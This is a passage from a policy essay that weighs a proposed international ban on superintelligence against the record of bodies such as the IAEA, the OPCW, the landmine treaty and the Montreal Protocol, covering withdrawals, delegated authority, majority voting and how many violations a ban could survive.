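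Three security bodies are a small sample, however, and none is an inspectorate. *MIA Dataset* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) lists the IAEA but not the OPCW among the organisations in the larger project. The smaller project includes neither. The IAEA is among the organisations that pool the most authority, and it can suspend a member by two-thirds votes of its Board and General Conference. States have therefore accepted a good deal of majority voting in the only nuclear inspectorate that either project scored. Like most organisations with high pooling, the IAEA has members all over the world and a narrow task, as would a body overseeing a ban.

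### How often states leave

A state that can leave an organisation keeps some control over it, whatever the voting rules. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Laurence Helfer, an American law professor, counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Withdrawal is therefore normal, though most countries stay in most of the treaties they join. Helfer argues that states also use the threat of leaving to renegotiate, and that an easy exit can persuade them to accept deeper commitments. If he is right, the draft would discourage some countries from joining by making it hard to leave.

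Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019), in *Hello, Goodbye*, found about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their interests had moved away from those of other members, or after another state had left. Nationalism did not explain most withdrawals. Long-standing democracies such as the United States, Britain, France and Canada were among the states that left most often. The designers of a ban should therefore worry less about one angry government leaving than about a departure that other states copy.

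Five countries left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in this way. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave six months' notice in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined and was using mines in Ukraine. All had left by February 2026. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty. Other members criticised the five, but nobody punished them.

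Leaving was harder for Ukraine. The landmine treaty says that a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing country is at war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for. Governments had agreed to the restriction on wartime withdrawal during peacetime, but Ukraine did not accept it when it wanted to leave during a war.

Five law-abiding democracies reconsidered the landmine ban because a neighbour was outside it. Members of a ban on superintelligence could do the same if a rival stayed out and seemed to be making progress. The draft provides for stopping the rival and taking the chips of anyone who leaves. Both steps make sense if the danger is real, but they go well beyond anything the landmine treaty's members faced.

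Powerful states can leave on a much larger scale. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, 31 of them linked to the UN. The list included the main UN climate treaty but not the IAEA or the OPCW. Two weeks later the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect. When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed. The United States gave the notice, but according to the WHO it left about $260 million unpaid, and the organisation could not make it pay.

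These departures are strong evidence against the claim that no country can escape an international body once it has power. They are weaker evidence about small countries, which may depend on an organisation's money or on trade with its members. The main exception is the Security Council's orders, which no state can avoid by leaving a treaty. The UN Charter has no procedure for leaving the UN.

### Is delegated power a myth?

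Experts disagree about how to interpret this evidence. In *The Myth of International Delegation*, Guzman and Landsidle (2008) argue that states very rarely delegate meaningful power, that they limit it carefully when they do, and that national governments still make the decisions in every field. The low average scores and the weak powers of most bodies in the table support this view. The IAEA, for example, can declare that a country has broken its commitments, but it cannot force its way into a site.

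Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore (2004), in *Rules for the World*, argue that international organisations are bureaucracies, which gain authority from their expertise and from seeming impartial. They can use this authority to define what counts as a problem and who is qualified to solve it. One of their cases is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which governments created to help countries through temporary shortages of foreign currency. Its economists came to believe that the shortages had domestic causes, and the conditions on its loans expanded to cover countries' budgets and economic policies. Member governments approved the loans, but the staff's ideas shaped the terms.

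Barnett and Finnemore argue that bureaucracies can also do too little. In their study of the UN Secretariat during the Rwandan genocide of 1994, officials had learned that peacekeepers should stay neutral and act only with the consent of the warring sides, and applying those rules led them to see doing nothing as the right choice. An AI inspectorate could fail in the same way by treating a dangerous project as acceptable because its paperwork was in order.

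Guzman and Landsidle discuss who has the legal power to decide, while Barnett and Finnemore discuss whose judgement the deciders rely on, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. The inspections in Iraq illustrate both. The inspectors had influence, and governments around the world cited their reports, but the United States and Britain chose to ignore them and invaded before the inspections were finished.

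The technical body in the MIRI draft would have more of this influence than most inspectorates, because it would decide which training methods are acceptable and propose which research is too dangerous to allow. Few foreign ministries could check such judgements. The United States and China could, because they have their own AI experts and intelligence services, and they also have a veto. Guzman and Landsidle's view would therefore describe the two founders fairly well, but Barnett and Finnemore's would better fit many smaller countries.

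American lawyers have raised a related worry about democracy. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, quotes the law professor John Yoo, who warned against giving rulemaking power to organisations "that lack American openness and accountability". McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, argues that delegating to an international body causes deeper problems than delegating to a domestic agency, because voters have less influence over the international body and its officials are harder to keep to their task. This concern is reasonable even if such delegations are rare, since a ban could involve one.

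National courts can limit the domestic effect of international rulings. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that Texas did not have to obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice about Mexican prisoners, because Congress had not made such judgments enforceable in American courts. The United States remained bound under international law, but Texas executed Medellín, one of the prisoners, later that year. This protection works best in countries that have independent courts and that other states hesitate to pressure.

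### The ozone treaty and majority votes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the strongest counterexample to the view that states are bound only by rules they accept one by one. All UN members have joined it. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without each country having to ratify the change.

The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a proposal passes with the support of two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries that have later deadlines and a majority of the remaining countries. If all 198 parties voted, 132 could tighten a limit, and the new limit would normally bind the other 66 parties six months after they received official notice. Neither the United States nor China has a veto. The original rule gave the largest users more weight by requiring the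 majority to include countries that accounted for at least half of all consumption.

The parties have tightened limits several times. In 2007 they agreed to end production of one group of chemicals, HCFCs, about ten years earlier than planned. But they have always reached consensus, so nobody knows how a large country would react to losing a vote. The possibility of a vote may still have encouraged holdouts to compromise.

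The power covers only chemicals already in the treaty. To add new ones, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They adopted one in 2016 to cover HFCs, which had replaced many of the older chemicals and contribute to global warming.

A ban on superintelligence could copy this division. A large majority of parties could lower the limit on training runs, while any ban on a new kind of research would need each country's ratification. The founders would lose their privileges over the limits, and no country would be bound by a new kind of duty it hadn't accepted. Six months might be too long to wait after a breakthrough, so negotiators might still want an emergency power like the Director-General's.

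The International Maritime Organization avoids waiting for ratification in a different way. Since 1972, it has presumed that a country accepts a new rule unless the country objects by a deadline. According to Hooghe and colleagues, members adopted this procedure because collecting enough ratifications became harder as the organisation grew. It is faster than ordinary ratification and still lets each country refuse. For an AI ban, that ability to refuse could be a serious weakness, because one country that rejected a lower limit could host the training runs that everyone else had banned.

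The Montreal Protocol on ozone also had advantages that a ban on superintelligence would lack. Companies found substitutes for most of the chemicals, and rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. Nobody has a substitute for more capable AI that offers the same profits and military uses. The protocol shows that nearly every government will accept majority decisions on a technical limit when compliance is affordable, but not whether they would when it is expensive.

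Even this rule has limits inside the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American judges could not enforce a decision by the Protocol's parties about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. It treated the decision as an international commitment, partly because it doubted that Congress could let an international meeting make federal law. The ruling did not concern the formal tightening of limits, but it suggests that an AI ban would need clear US legislation.

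### Limits of the evidence

These studies cover only treaties that governments were willing to sign. Governments rejected the Baruch Plan, so its proposed Authority has no score. If states mostly refuse strong bodies, the ones they accept will tend to look weak, which is little evidence of whether a weak body could enforce a harder ban. Zürn and colleagues also sampled only organisations still active in 2012, which leaves out those that had failed completely.

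The same problem affects evidence that states usually keep their promises. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) argues that compliance is often high because treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway, and that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Supporters of a ban therefore can't rely only on the good record of light regimes. Critics have a similar problem, because the record contains few strong authorities that might have abused their power.

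Measures based on formal rules also leave out some of the pressure that states put on each other. Every OPCW member formally had an equal vote in 2002, but the United States still forced out the organisation's head. Zürn and colleagues defend their focus on written rules because other researchers can check them, and because states feel less bound by informal practices when their interests clash. That focus is sensible for comparing organisations, but it gives the UN the same authority score, 0.62, over Iraq as over the United States, although only the United States has a veto.

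The greatest difference between the past regimes and a ban on superintelligence is how many violations each could survive. The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties each had at least one member that secretly broke the rules, and the treaties carried on. Supporters of a ban believe that if one violator completed a superintelligence, it could kill everyone.

A global ban is less likely to hold when more countries are able to break it. Suppose, to illustrate with invented numbers, that each of 190 countries has a 99.9 per cent chance of obeying a ban in any given year, and that their choices are independent. The chance that all of them obey for ten years is 0.999^1900, or about 15 per cent. If only ten countries were able to build a superintelligence, the chance that all ten obey for ten years would be 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. This is why supporters want to keep the number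 of capable countries small, and why countries outside that group might suspect their motives.

However, if a ban set its limits well below the dangerous level, breaking them would not immediately produce a superintelligence, and the ban could survive violations as long as inspectors caught each one early. It would then depend mostly on monitoring. Past organisations tell us little about how much monitoring states would accept, because they have rarely had to ask for so much.
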